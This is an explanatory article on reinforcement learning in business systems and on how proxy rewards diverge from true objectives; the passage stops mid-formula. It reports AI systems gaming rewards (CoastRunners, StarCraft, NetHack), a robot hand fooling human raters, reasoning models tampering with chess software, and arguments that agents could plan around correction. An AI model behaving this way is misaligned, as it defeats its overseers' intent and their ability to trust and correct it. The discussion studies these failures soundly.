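# Reinforcement learning in real-world decisions: how simple objectives and ambiguous rules create risk

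## What reinforcement learning is and where it makes decisions

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximise its total reward over time. The reward is a number, and engineers decide what it measures. RL first drew wide attention through board games and video games. Companies now also use it to bid for advertising space, restock warehouses and match drivers with passengers.

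### The learning loop

An online shop might use an RL system to decide each week whether to offer a returning customer no discount, 10 per cent off or 20 per cent off. The state is the shop's record of the customer at that moment (past purchases, days since the last visit, offers already taken up). The action is the discount the system chooses. The reward is the shop's profit from that customer, counted a week later. By then the customer's record has changed, so the system starts from a new state and chooses again.

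The policy is the rule that picks an action for each state, and the system learns by changing the policy as rewards come in. Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021) explain in *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a reward indicates how good an action was, but not which action would have been best. The system therefore has to try actions whose results are uncertain, a process called exploration.

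An offer that pays this week can cost money over the month, so the quantity to maximise is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward t steps from now. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and it has nothing to do with the shop's discounts. Suppose a 20 per cent offer brings €10 of profit this week but teaches the customer to wait for offers, so that the next two weeks bring €2 each. With no discount the three weeks bring €4, €6 and €6. At γ = 0.9 the sums are:

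- 20 per cent off: 10 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 = 13.42
- no discount: 4 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 6 = 14.26

Offering no discount has the higher sum. If an engineer changes only γ, to 0.5, the sums for the same customer become 11.50 and 8.50, and the 20 per cent offer has the higher one.

Commercial systems differ widely in that setting. Rawat (2026) reports in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that the pricing system on Tmall, Alibaba's online marketplace, used γ = 0.99 per day, so money earned 69 days ahead counted about half as much as money earned immediately. A hotel chain's system added up its rewards without discounting.

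Future rewards are unknown when a system chooses an action, so many RL systems store an estimate of the return for each combination of state and action, written Q(s, a). In Q-learning, a standard method, the system responds to each new reward by moving the estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate available in the next state. Suppose the shop's estimate for a 20 per cent offer is 12. The offer brings in €10, the best estimate for the customer's new state is 3, and γ is 0.9, so the target is 10 + 0.9 × 3 = 12.7. If the system moves the estimate a tenth of the way, the new estimate is 12.07. Over thousands of customers, the estimate for an offer that starts a bad habit comes to reflect the later losses from that habit.

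The hotel chain China Lodging Group ran a system similar to the imaginary shop's in five Shanghai hotels from March to June 2015. The system chose an average discount of 10, 20 or 30 per cent. The state recorded how far the booking period had run and how much revenue each room had brought in so far, and the reward was the money from reservations. Nine times in ten the policy chose the discount with the highest estimate. Otherwise it chose one at random, never more than one step away. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8 per cent against a weighted composite of other hotels in the city. This is a large effect, but the group of hotels was very small.

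### Acting and predicting

Supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, fits a model to past examples and scores it on accuracy. A supervised model in the shop might predict who will buy this week. Even if every prediction were right, the model wouldn't show who should get a discount, because a customer who is certain to buy doesn't need one. An RL system is scored on what happens after it acts. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with video recommendations, where a supervised model predicts watch time and an RL system maximises it.

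Acting also changes the data, and Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three ways this happens. In control feedback, a fixed rule responds to what it measures, as a thermostat does when the room cools. In behavioural feedback, the rule itself changes with experience. Exogenous feedback occurs outside the system's model of its task, as when rival shops match the offers, customers swap tips about how to get them, or conditions drift for reasons the state does not record. A supervised model can create similar loops if its owners keep retraining it on new data, so the difference from RL is partly one of degree.

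A system that acts on a number is only as good as the number, and three terms describe how the two can come apart.

The true objective is what the people responsible for a system want from it, including what they never wrote down. The shop's owners want lasting profit, customers who trust them, and regulators who have no cause for complaint.

A proxy reward is a measurable quantity used in place of the true objective, such as weekly profit per customer, clicks, watch time or revenue per visitor.

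Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true objective. If the shop books refunds in a separate account, its system can hack the reward by offering large discounts to customers who buy a lot and return most of it.

### Five kinds of system

The term RL covers systems with quite different risks. Some keep learning while they are in use. Rawat describes one such system, a dispatcher that the ride-hailing company DiDi has run. It keeps a table estimating how much a driver at each location will earn by the end of the day. Every two seconds a conventional matching program uses those estimates in pairing drivers with passengers, and every ten seconds the system updates the table from the latest trips. In a two-week test across five cities, driver income rose by 1.3 per cent on average, although it stayed flat or fell slightly in the smallest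 markets.

In a bandit, the simplest RL problem, a system repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the one it chose. A contextual bandit also uses the current state to choose, but ignores any effect of its choice on later states, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (Zhou, Loh and colleagues, 2026) describes a contextual bandit that Pinterest uses when bidding in advertising auctions on behalf of advertisers. An ordinary feedback controller adjusts the bids every few seconds. Once a day, the learned policy sets two of that controller's parameters for each campaign. It can raise or lower each parameter by a fixed percentage or leave it unchanged, which gives nine possible actions.

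With γ = 0, the shop's algorithm would compare only €10 with €4 and offer 20 per cent every time. It would not account for the customer's growing habit of waiting. Gilbert and colleagues see some safety in this, because an algorithm that does not plan ahead cannot plan to manipulate people over long periods. It can still cause gradual harm that its reward does not measure.

Offline RL learns a policy from records of past decisions and their results, with no trials during training. Meta trained its advertising bidder this way because, according to Rawat, a half-trained policy on live traffic could lose millions of dollars within hours. Engineers first added small random variations to the existing bids for two weeks, which reduced performance by about half a per cent, and then trained the policy on the log of roughly 200,000 campaigns. The log had no results for untried bids, so the training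 objective included a penalty that lowered the estimated value of bids outside the recorded range. The policy then produced gains of 0.17 and 0.16 per cent in two live tests. Real systems often mix these types of RL. Pinterest's bandit also trains on logs, and it refreshes them by spending part of each campaign's budget on random settings.

Language models trained with RL receive a reward only during training. *PandaAI* (2026), which builds a language model for quantitative finance, follows the common procedure, in which the model writes a complete response to a sampled prompt and a separate reward model gives it a single score. The reward model is trained to predict which of two responses a user would prefer, so the reward is a prediction of human judgement. *PandaAI* also uses feedback from simulated execution. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the training of reasoning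 models within the same framework. Rawat classes learning from human feedback as a training-time application that offers little insight into systems that control a live process, such as bidding or dispatch.

Finally, a shop could connect a commercial language model to its pricing tools and write "maximise this quarter's profit" in the instructions. This is a language-model agent with a prompted goal. The shop's profit does not change the model's parameters, and the model has to interpret the written goal. Its developer may well have trained it with RL, but on other tasks. If such an agent deceives a customer, we cannot attribute the deception to training on a profit reward, so it is weak evidence about what such training would produce.

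### Human-driven RL

Many companies get a similar result without an RL algorithm. Their engineers train ordinary predictive models, write rules that turn the predictions into decisions, watch a business metric, and keep the changes that raise it. Gilbert and colleagues call this "human-driven RL". The engineers do the exploring and updating, and the metric serves as the reward.

DiDi is again an example. *GenMatch* (2026) describes the company's deployed dispatching pipeline and compares a new method with it in five international cities. The pipeline predicts business outcomes separately for each pairing of driver and order, combines the predictions using a value function that engineers wrote by hand, and passes the result to a matching program. The two accounts of DiDi may concern different markets or years, but a published RL deployment is poor evidence that the firm still runs RL everywhere.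 Someone worried about the effects of maximising a metric should care about both RL and pipelines like this one. One real difference is that human engineers can notice a silly result and stop, but only if they are looking at more than the metric.

### Where companies use RL

In 2021 Whittlestone and colleagues named only a few early uses of reinforcement learning: personalised notifications at Facebook, cooling in Google's data centres, J.P. Morgan's electronic trading system LOXM, and some applications in robotics and manufacturing. Facebook's learned policy decided whether to send or drop each candidate notification. It replaced a supervised system that, as Rawat explains, could not capture value that arrived long after the decision to send. Tmall began its pricing experiments in July 2018. In one of them, the learned policy marked down 500 luxury items and stayed profitable, while staff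 who priced 2,000 similar items by hand went below cost to clear their stock.

The largest recent case is in logistics. As of October 2025, an RL policy called DeepStock decided replenishment orders for all of Alibaba's Tmall products, more than 100,000 items across about twenty warehouses. After the full rollout in April 2025, stock sat on the shelves for one or two days less than in a simulation of the old system, with no more shortages. An earlier pilot showed a reduction of nine and a half days, but on hand-picked products. Rawat, who summarises the company's 2026 paper, advises treating it as industrial evidence that no outsider has audited.

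Advertising has produced the most papers. In a seven-day live test, Pinterest's system cut the cost per click by 0.25 per cent with revenue flat. For campaigns that ended during the test, the cost per click rose by an estimated 0.18 per cent, which is consistent with a design that prioritises spending the leftover budget over saving money as the deadline nears. Pinterest took $4.2 billion in advertising revenue in 2025, so even small percentage changes can involve large sums. *HOBA* (2026) reports a live test of learned bidding agents on 4,982 campaigns in December 2025, on "a major advertising platform". *AHBid* (2026) ran for two weeks in August 2025, but it combines a generative planner with a control algorithm, so the label RL fits it less well.

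Recent evidence from pricing and finance is thinner. The pricing deployments Rawat documents date from 2015 and 2018, and he leaves trading to other surveys, so LOXM remains the clearest named example in trading. He concludes that field applications outside games, robotics and language models are rare and that few are adequately documented. In the successful ones, the learned policy controls very little: an average discount, nine settings of a bidding controller, or one term in a matching formula. These narrow limits keep the gains small and presumably keep accidents small too. Almost all the figures come from firms describing their own systems, and firms have little reason to publish failures.

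### Which companies disclose the reward

Firms are more open about the reward than one might expect, but tend to be vaguer about the related numbers. The Pinterest entry below comes from Zhou and colleagues, and the others come from Rawat's survey.

| System | Reward | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| China Lodging Group, discounts | Payments for reservations, net of cancellations | Nothing important |
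| Tmall, prices | Revenue or profit per visitor, or its change over time | Actual conversion rates (the results are rescaled) |
| Tmall, restocking | Fewer days out of stock and faster turnover; one percentage point of the former is worth about two days of the latter | Implementation details |
| Pinterest, ad bidding | Change in budget spent and in cost per click, relative to the old controller | Little; the paper prints the formula |
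| Meta, ad bidding | Value of the auctions won | The performance metric behind the reported gains |
| DiDi, dispatch | Drivers' fares, now and later | The company's primary metric |
| Facebook, notifications | Weighted sum of activity and interactions, with a penalty for sending | The weights |

The gaps matter most for Facebook, because the weights determine how many extra interactions justify one more interruption. Gilbert and colleagues want companies to document such choices in "Reward Reports". When a company publishes its formula, outsiders can at least check whose interests it includes. Pinterest's formula has terms for the advertiser's costs and for spending the advertiser's budget, which is Pinterest's revenue, but no term for the people who see the advertisements.

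## How games differ from open-ended domains

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that DeepMind trained partly by RL, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. A shop also has a number to maximise, but it is an open-ended domain because nobody can list in advance everything it could do, what would follow, or whom it would affect. David Silver and Richard Sutton, prominent advocates of RL, acknowledge that this difference matters. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that game-playing systems never moved from closed problems with one precisely defined reward to open-ended problems with many seemingly ill-defined rewards.

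### Go and a shop compared

| | Go | An online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Is the score the aim? | Yes: players want to win, and the score records who won | No: weekly profit stands in for lasting profit, trust and lawful conduct |
| What kind of rules apply? | Constitutive: an illegal stone is not a move | Mostly regulative: a sale based on a false claim is still a sale |
| Does a perfect simulator exist? | Yes: any program that contains the rules | No: only records of past customers and rough models |
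| What does a mistake cost? | One practice game | Money, customers, or harm that nobody can undo |
| Who feels the effects but is absent from the model? | Almost nobody | Suppliers, staff, rival shops, a customer's family |
| Does the setting change in response? | The opponent adapts, but the rules stay fixed | Customers learn, rivals copy, lawmakers react |

A Go program that wins with an unusual strategy has still achieved its owners' goal. But a system that runs a shop may make its profit by harming customers, and the profit figure would be the same as if it had treated them well.

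A Go program can still affect people outside its own games. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. In it, Silver recalls that AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, developed its own opening patterns and that these became the norm in top-level competition. But players chose to learn from the program, and a bad opening could at worst lose them a game.

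In both settings, someone responds to the system's actions. AlphaGo Zero trained by playing against itself, so its opponent improved along with it and every response occurred during training. The shop's customers respond for reasons that its records don't show. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) points out that a system serving users never observes their mental state, so a real change in what they want can look like random noise.

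### Constitutive and regulative rules

In *Speech Acts* (1969), the philosopher John Searle distinguished constitutive rules from regulative ones. A constitutive rule defines an activity, so an action that breaks it doesn't count as a move in that activity. The rules of chess are constitutive because without them people could still move the pieces, but they wouldn't be playing chess. A regulative rule governs an activity that would exist without it. The law against deceptive advertising is an example, since companies would still advertise if it were repealed.

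Games and open-ended domains differ in the actions available to a learning system. A Go program picks from the legal points on the board. It can't learn to place two stones at once, because the software has no such action. But if the shop's system can write the text beside a price, it can write "was €80, now €40" about a coat that never cost €80. When a customer buys the coat, the system's reward goes up. Any legal enforcement comes later, and only if a customer complains and a regulator has time to investigate.

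Games have regulative rules too. A chess player who secretly consults a computer makes legal moves, and the tournament organisers have to catch him. Conversely, engineers can make some commercial rules as impossible to break as those of Go. The Shanghai hotel system could choose only among three average discounts, so it had no way to publish a false price. This works for rules that someone can state exactly and software can check. "Do not mislead" is not such a rule, and many business customs aren't written down. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) quotes another writer's remark that people continuously negotiate informal rules but not the rules of chess.

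When engineers can't build a rule into the list of actions, they can write it as a constraint:

maximise R(π) subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ Vₖ for every rule k

Here π is the policy, R(π) is its total reward, Cₖ(π) measures how much it breaks rule k, and Vₖ is the largest violation the operator will accept. For the shop, R could be profit, C₁ the number of false price claims per month, and V₁ zero. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also describe a variant in which the system learns a policy for each possible limit, and the operator then picks a trade-off between reward and violations. They think this is closer to common practice, where a small violation may be acceptable in return for a large gain. The variant would make no sense in Go, where illegal moves are never allowed, however much they would help a player.

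Both versions depend on somebody writing the rule down and counting the breaches. According to Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, operators often assume safety limits without stating them, and past records contain very few breaches for a system to learn from. Their examples are mostly physical limits, such as a maximum temperature. The problem is probably worse for a rule about fairness or honesty, because people disagree about what counts as a breach.

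### Practice and the price of mistakes

AlphaGo Zero trained by playing against itself for 40 days, and losing those games did no harm. A shop has no comparable way to practice. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that real systems rarely have a good simulator, so the training data must come from the system in use, which has to perform acceptably while it learns. Learning may also be slow, because the time between decisions can range from an hour to several months, and in online advertising or drug therapy the reward may take months to arrive.

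A company could try to build a simulator from its records, but a learning system may exploit the simulator's errors. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained an agent inside the imitation. The agent learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from shooting or put out their fireballs as they formed, which is impossible in the real game. Similarly, a simulated shop might contain customers who never lose patience, and a policy that relied on their patience would look profitable in the simulator but not with real customers.

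The low stakes of games also affect which strategies are worth learning. Diplodocus, a program that Meta built for the board game Diplomacy, tended to play Germany as a naval power, which left its western border open to France. Most French players didn't attack, and the strategy did very well. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who contributed his account to *AI Finds A Way*, suspects that he could raise his own average by copying it, but he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. As Dharna and colleagues explain, RL favours whatever has the highest expected reward, while human experts often give more weight to the worst case. A bankrupt shop can't start again the way a defeated Diplomacy player can. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues therefore want engineers to check how well a policy works for the worst-off user as well as the average one.

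These are a few of the nine challenges on their list, which also includes unspecified rewards and operators who want explanations. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) formally defines all of them except explainability and provides test environments that reproduce them. Such tests can imitate delay and noise but not an aim that nobody has written down, since researchers need a reward before they can run the test. Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues (2025) found in *Gym4ReaL* that most benchmarks still assumed a fully visible and unchanging world. On the more realistic tasks they built, standard RL algorithms were competitive with rule-based controllers. So ordinary RL can cope with a fair amount of real-world complexity if someone has supplied a suitable reward.

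### Domains between a game and a shop

Whittlestone and colleagues name four conditions under which deep RL (RL with large neural networks) works best:

- a well-defined environment, in which engineers can specify the observations and the actions and treat time as a series of steps
- a clear reward that suits the task, gives enough information to learn from and is hard to game
- plenty of data, which for RL means quick and easy interaction
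- plenty of computing power

Go meets all four conditions. The shop can rent computing power and draw up an adequate list of observations and actions, but its feedback is slow and its reward is easy to game. Whittlestone and colleagues wrote in 2021 that real problems rarely meet all four, and that this was holding back deployment. The conditions describe when RL works, but they don't address safety because none of them concerns people outside the model. A system could meet all four and still make its money at a third party's expense.

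Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, gives outsiders more weight. In Interconnects' *Constructing Axes for Reinforcement Learning Policy* he proposes three axes for deciding how much oversight a use of RL needs. They are how well engineers can model the thing they want to control, how far the effects stay inside that model, and how much regulation already exists. He applies them to several domains, though not always to all three axes:

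| Domain | Can engineers model it? | Do the effects stay inside the model? | Does regulation help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Yes, the physics is well known | Yes, though a failure would reach many people | Somewhat, because grids are utilities |
| Transport routing | Yes | Partly | Yes, cars already have many rules to follow |
| Medical treatment | Poorly, since biology is harder than circuits | Not rated | Yes, including trials against standard care |
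| Automatic trading | Poorly | No, they extend far beyond the accounts involved | Little more is likely until something breaks |

Lambert calls this a first pass, and the entries are quick judgements. A shop would score badly on the first axis because nobody has equations for how customers behave, but better on the third because consumer law is extensive.

None of the three axes measures how clear the reward is. Tom Zick, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Between Games and Apocalyptic Robots*, argues that the harder success is to describe in a domain, the more prone that domain is to bad outcomes. This seems right, but a clear reward doesn't rule out bad outcomes. Trading has the clearest reward of the four domains, which is to make money and keep making it, and Lambert still expects more flash crashes, in which prices suddenly collapse.

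### Games that went wrong

Even in games, the reward can fail to match the intended goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and these points were the agent's reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way up the track. The agent didn't finish the course, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

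CoastRunners runs entirely in software, so its crashes do no real damage. It resembles the shop on only one of the six points, in that its score was not the aim. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim. Dharna and colleagues add that the result depended on the map, since the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been placed differently or there had been no lagoon. Nobody could have judged whether the reward was safe from the scoring rule alone.

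Dharna and colleagues sort failures like this into two overlapping categories. CoastRunners had a flawed reward. The agent stayed within the game's rules and maximised a score that didn't match what the designers wanted. In other cases the environment is under-constrained, so the agent can use a glitch or an omission to skip the task, even if the reward is sensible. Designers fix a flawed reward by changing what earns points, and an under-constrained environment by repairing the software or adding a rule they had taken for granted.

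The strategy game StarCraft II provides an example of each category. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units. Some enemies had shields that grew back, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of finishing the enemy off. In another experiment, the agents ran out of the area in which the learned policy had control, and the game's built-in computer player took over and fought the battle for them. Because the reward was rising, the researchers thought training was going well until they looked at what the agents were doing. They then repaired the boundary. If they had instead added a penalty for leaving the area, Dharna and colleagues would have classed the case as a flawed reward, so the line between the categories depends partly on how people choose to fix the problem.

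A stronger learner can find loopholes that weaker ones missed. One task in the dungeon game NetHack is to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) built an agent that succeeded an unprecedented 40 per cent of the time, using a trick that earlier algorithms had not found. The agent stayed on the first level, killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, and waited for a nearby monster to look like the Oracle. The software that checked for success counted this as reaching the Oracle.

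Dharna and colleagues chose their cases for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often RL goes wrong. But in these cases, competent researchers missed simple loopholes in small environments they could reset at will. A shop's managers have a larger environment to monitor and less reason to be suspicious when the metric rises.

Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) found a different weakness in chess. When told to beat a strong chess program, some reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps before answering) interfered with the game's software. The rules of chess were still strict, but the models could operate the computer that ran the game, so they weren't limited to moving pieces. A game is a closed domain only if the agent can do nothing except make moves. Because the goal came from a prompt, the result is less relevant to RL training than to situations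 such as a shop giving a language-model agent access to its email and price list.

Physical equipment can be open in the same way. Bird and Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to develop a circuit that would produce a steady electrical rhythm. One high-scoring circuit turned out to be a radio receiver that was picking up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

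### Is a clear measurement enough?

Silver and Sutton are optimistic that reinforcement learning can move from games to the real world. They argue that the world is full of usable rewards, including profit, sales, exam results and health metrics. They call these signals grounded because they measure the effects of an action. A human rater usually judges an action before anyone knows its effects, as when an expert approves a cake recipe that nobody has baked. A system trained on the expert's approval can't discover anything the expert fails to appreciate. Such a system might miss a move like AlphaGo's 37th in its second game against Lee, which Go players at first suspected was the operator's mistake.

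Raters are also easy to fool. In a 2017 experiment, people watched video clips of a robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A sensor that recorded whether the object had left the table would have been harder to trick.

Silver and Sutton concede that a single signal, such as profit, doesn't seem to give users a system they can steer, so they sketch a reward with two levels. At the lower level, the system maximises a mixture of grounded signals. If a user asks to get fitter, the mixture might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. At the upper level, the user reports how satisfied they are, and a neural network adjusts the mixture. They argue that if a system started to make far too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the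 Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when they see someone gaming them, and they admit that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. Silver is now pursuing this programme at the company Ineffable Intelligence, which avoids human data altogether, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of RL agents, says he thinks the plan would fail. A system could raise a step count by strapping the user's tracker to a paint shaker, raise a Spanish exam result by bribing the examiner, or improve the fitness measures by forcing the user to exercise under threat of death. He argues that if every available mixture of signals leads to dangerous behaviour, even a clever method for choosing among the mixtures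 can't find a safe one. Adding user feedback doesn't help, because a system could pressure the user into giving good feedback.

Byrnes's examples involve two separate faults. In the paint shaker example, the measurement is wrong. The tracker shows thousands of steps that the user never walked, and better sensors would help. When the system forces the user to exercise, the steps are real, but the reward leaves out other things the user wants, such as being able to sit down. Better sensors wouldn't fix that.

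Profit has the same weakness, however well accountants measure it. Lambert makes the point numerically in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*: anything that the reward leaves out has a weight of 0. Suppose the shop makes €10,000 a week, and five customers a week buy delivery insurance by mistake. If the system ticks the insurance box in advance, profit rises to €10,400 and 300 customers buy it by mistake. A profit reward favours the ticked box. Suppose also that the owners would give up €5 to avoid misleading one customer. Then the two options are worth:

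- box empty: 10,000 − 5 × 5 = €9,975
- box ticked: 10,400 − 300 × 5 = €8,900

The ticked box earns €400 more than the empty one but misleads 295 more people, so an owner who would give up more than about €1.36 to avoid misleading one person should leave it empty. The reward includes no value for avoiding this, although nobody chose to set that value at zero and all the figures in the accounts are correct.

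Feedback from the owners could supply the missing weight, as Silver and Sutton suggest, if the owners hear the complaints and care about them. Byrnes agrees that this kind of correction works today. Engineers train a system, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves and change the reward. He expects the method to fail once systems can foresee the correction and plan around it. He supports this prediction with reasoning and examples, but it concerns agents far more capable than a policy that can only choose among three discounts and has no way to threaten anyone.

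Even without powerful AI, feedback can miss harm because the person giving it may not be the person harmed. Lambert imagines students asking their AI systems to maximise their class rank. Each student might be satisfied with their own system even as it harmed their classmates. In the shop, the owners rate the system, but the customers left with unwanted insurance don't.

Glukhov, an AI researcher at JPMorgan, wants designers to set limits before learning starts. In an earlier paper, Silver, Sutton and two co-authors argued that a kitchen robot whose only goal was cleanliness would have to acquire many abilities, including enough social intelligence to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the children. It can't learn by trial and error that killing is wrong, so somebody has to impose that limit, and a robot that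 can do more needs more limits. The rules of Go already contain all the limits a Go program needs, but Glukhov notes that somebody has to check the kitchen robot's limits again whenever the household changes, even when the only change is a new parakeet.

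## How a simple objective goes wrong when it is maximised

A reward of weekly profit gives honesty a weight of zero, so a system that maximises this reward will give up any amount of honesty for a little more profit. The owners' loss may be small or large, depending on how far the system goes and what happens when there is no honesty left to give up, as a small calculation shows.

### Ten units of effort

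Suppose the shop has ten units of effort. It puts x units into sales and y into honesty, such as checking its own claims and answering complaints. It measures only sales. The true value to the owners is √x + √y. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so the first unit put into either is worth more than the fifth. The shop starts with two units on sales, and a learning system then moves effort towards whatever raises the sales figure.

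| Sales (x) | Honesty (y) | True value if √x + √y | True value if ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 3.19 | −4.61 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | minus infinity |

The best split of the ten units is five and five, worth 4.47. Maximising sales puts all ten into sales, which is worth 3.16, or 29 per cent less. Increasing the allocation to sales from two units to five raises both the sales figure and the true value, so managers who check the results at that stage will find that the metric works well. Beyond five units, sales keep rising while the true value falls.

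With square roots the damage has a limit, because a shop with no honesty still gets 3.16 from its sales. The last column uses natural logarithms, so each tenfold cut in honesty lowers the value by about 2.3 units, and there is no limit to the loss. The square root might suit a shop that sends slightly pushy emails. The logarithm is closer to a case where people can't do without the neglected quality, such as the safety of a product.

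### When the loss is unlimited

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when an unlimited loss is certain. In its model, a person always wants more of several attributes of the world, but a robot's proxy objective depends on only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and the robot keeps raising the proxy for as long as it can. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could still trade a little of a missing attribute for a higher proxy value, so the state would not be final.

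This needn't be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable. For the true value to fall below any level one cares to name, the model needs the following:

- The proxy leaves out at least one attribute, and nobody changes the proxy.
- Trade-offs eventually turn bad. Formally, the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact (closed and bounded) for every u, where C(s) ≤ 0 means that the state s is possible and U(s) is its true value. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.
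- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do the damage.

Trade-offs usually turn bad because of diminishing returns. If the shop's true value were x + y, every split would be worth 10, and maximising sales would cost the owners nothing. The square-root version has diminishing returns, but its loss is limited because honesty can't drop below zero. The logarithmic version meets every condition if we measure sales and honesty in logarithms, because ln y has no lower limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse, that if the set isn't compact, a robot can maximise some incomplete proxy while the true value keeps returning above a fixed level.

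Their own example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and users' limited attention means the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. When the proxy contained only revenue and engagement quality, the true value rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting point. The same happened with every other pair of attributes. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best outcome is 5 for each, or 20 in total. Maximising revenue alone gives 10. Maximising revenue and engagement quality together gives about 14, so a second metric helps here but doesn't remove the problem.

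Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to avoid this. The first is to prevent the robot from affecting the omitted attributes, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. The shop could do this by reserving five units of effort for honesty, although in general somebody has to know what to protect. The second is for a person to keep updating the proxy so that it rewards whatever is most valuable at the moment. When the shop has two units on sales and eight on honesty, a little more sales effort is worth twice as much as a little more honesty. At five and five they are worth the same, so the owners should stop rewarding sales alone. Updating the proxy works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't waste what it takes from the omitted attributes. Without the second assumption, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch the robot off immediately.

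Reviewers questioned how well the results apply to current real-world settings, according to NeurIPS's meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). This worry is fair, because the theorem describes what happens in the limit and no company runs an unchanging objective for ever. The theorem is more useful for identifying which qualities omitted from the objective matter, namely those that compete with the metric for resources and can get very bad.

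### The same problem with employees

Economists had studied the problem in people long before. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Because the tasks compete for the employee's time, a larger bonus for a measured task draws effort away from the others. In one of their examples, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores might spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. When an important task is hard to measure, the employer may do best to reduce the bonus for the task that is easy to measure, and sometimes to pay a fixed salary.

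This advice assumes that employees will do some of each task without a bonus. A system trained from scratch on profit would learn nothing without the profit reward. A language model falls in between, because its earlier training gives it tendencies that don't depend on the latest reward.

Contracts are also incomplete. Writing down every case is costly or impossible, and the parties often leave gaps on purpose because they expect to learn more and renegotiate. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that rewards are incomplete for similar reasons, and that researchers should plan for a permanent gap between the reward and what people want. Updating the proxy, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest, is a form of renegotiation.

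### Do more tools make it worse?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI systems. Their system divides a limited amount of effort among N qualities, of which its evaluators measure only K. It behaves as if it gave each quality one of these weights:

- measured: λr + (1 − λ)w
- unmeasured: (1 − λ)w

Here w is what the quality is really worth and r is its weight in the reward. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the reward drives the system's behaviour, and the rest comes from what the system has learned of its developers' real aims. In the shop, let w and r both be 1 for sales, and let w be 1 and r be 0 for honesty. At λ = 0.5, sales have a weight of 1 and honesty has a weight of 0.5, and the system puts eight units into sales and two into honesty. At λ = 0.9, the split is about 9.9 to 0.1.

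Whenever λ is above zero and evaluators measure only some qualities, the unmeasured ones get less effort than they should. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium, not a bug that engineers can fix. This follows from their assumptions, but the loss may be tiny. At λ = 0.01 the shop's split would be 5.05 to 4.95, which is too small a difference for the owners to notice.

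They also propose an index for predicting which qualities a system will overdo, calculated by dividing the system's weight for a quality by w. They read a value below 1 as a sign of too little effort, but this can be wrong. If r is 0.9 and λ is 0.5, the index for sales is 0.95, yet the system puts 7.8 units into sales when the best amount is 5. The index is more useful for comparing qualities with each other.

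Their most striking claim is that evaluators cover a shrinking share of the qualities as a system gains tools. Each tool brings at least one quality to check, namely whether the system uses the tool correctly. Each pair of tools that interact brings another, such as whether the system passes the right output from one to the other. With T tools,

N ≥ T + αT(T − 1)/2

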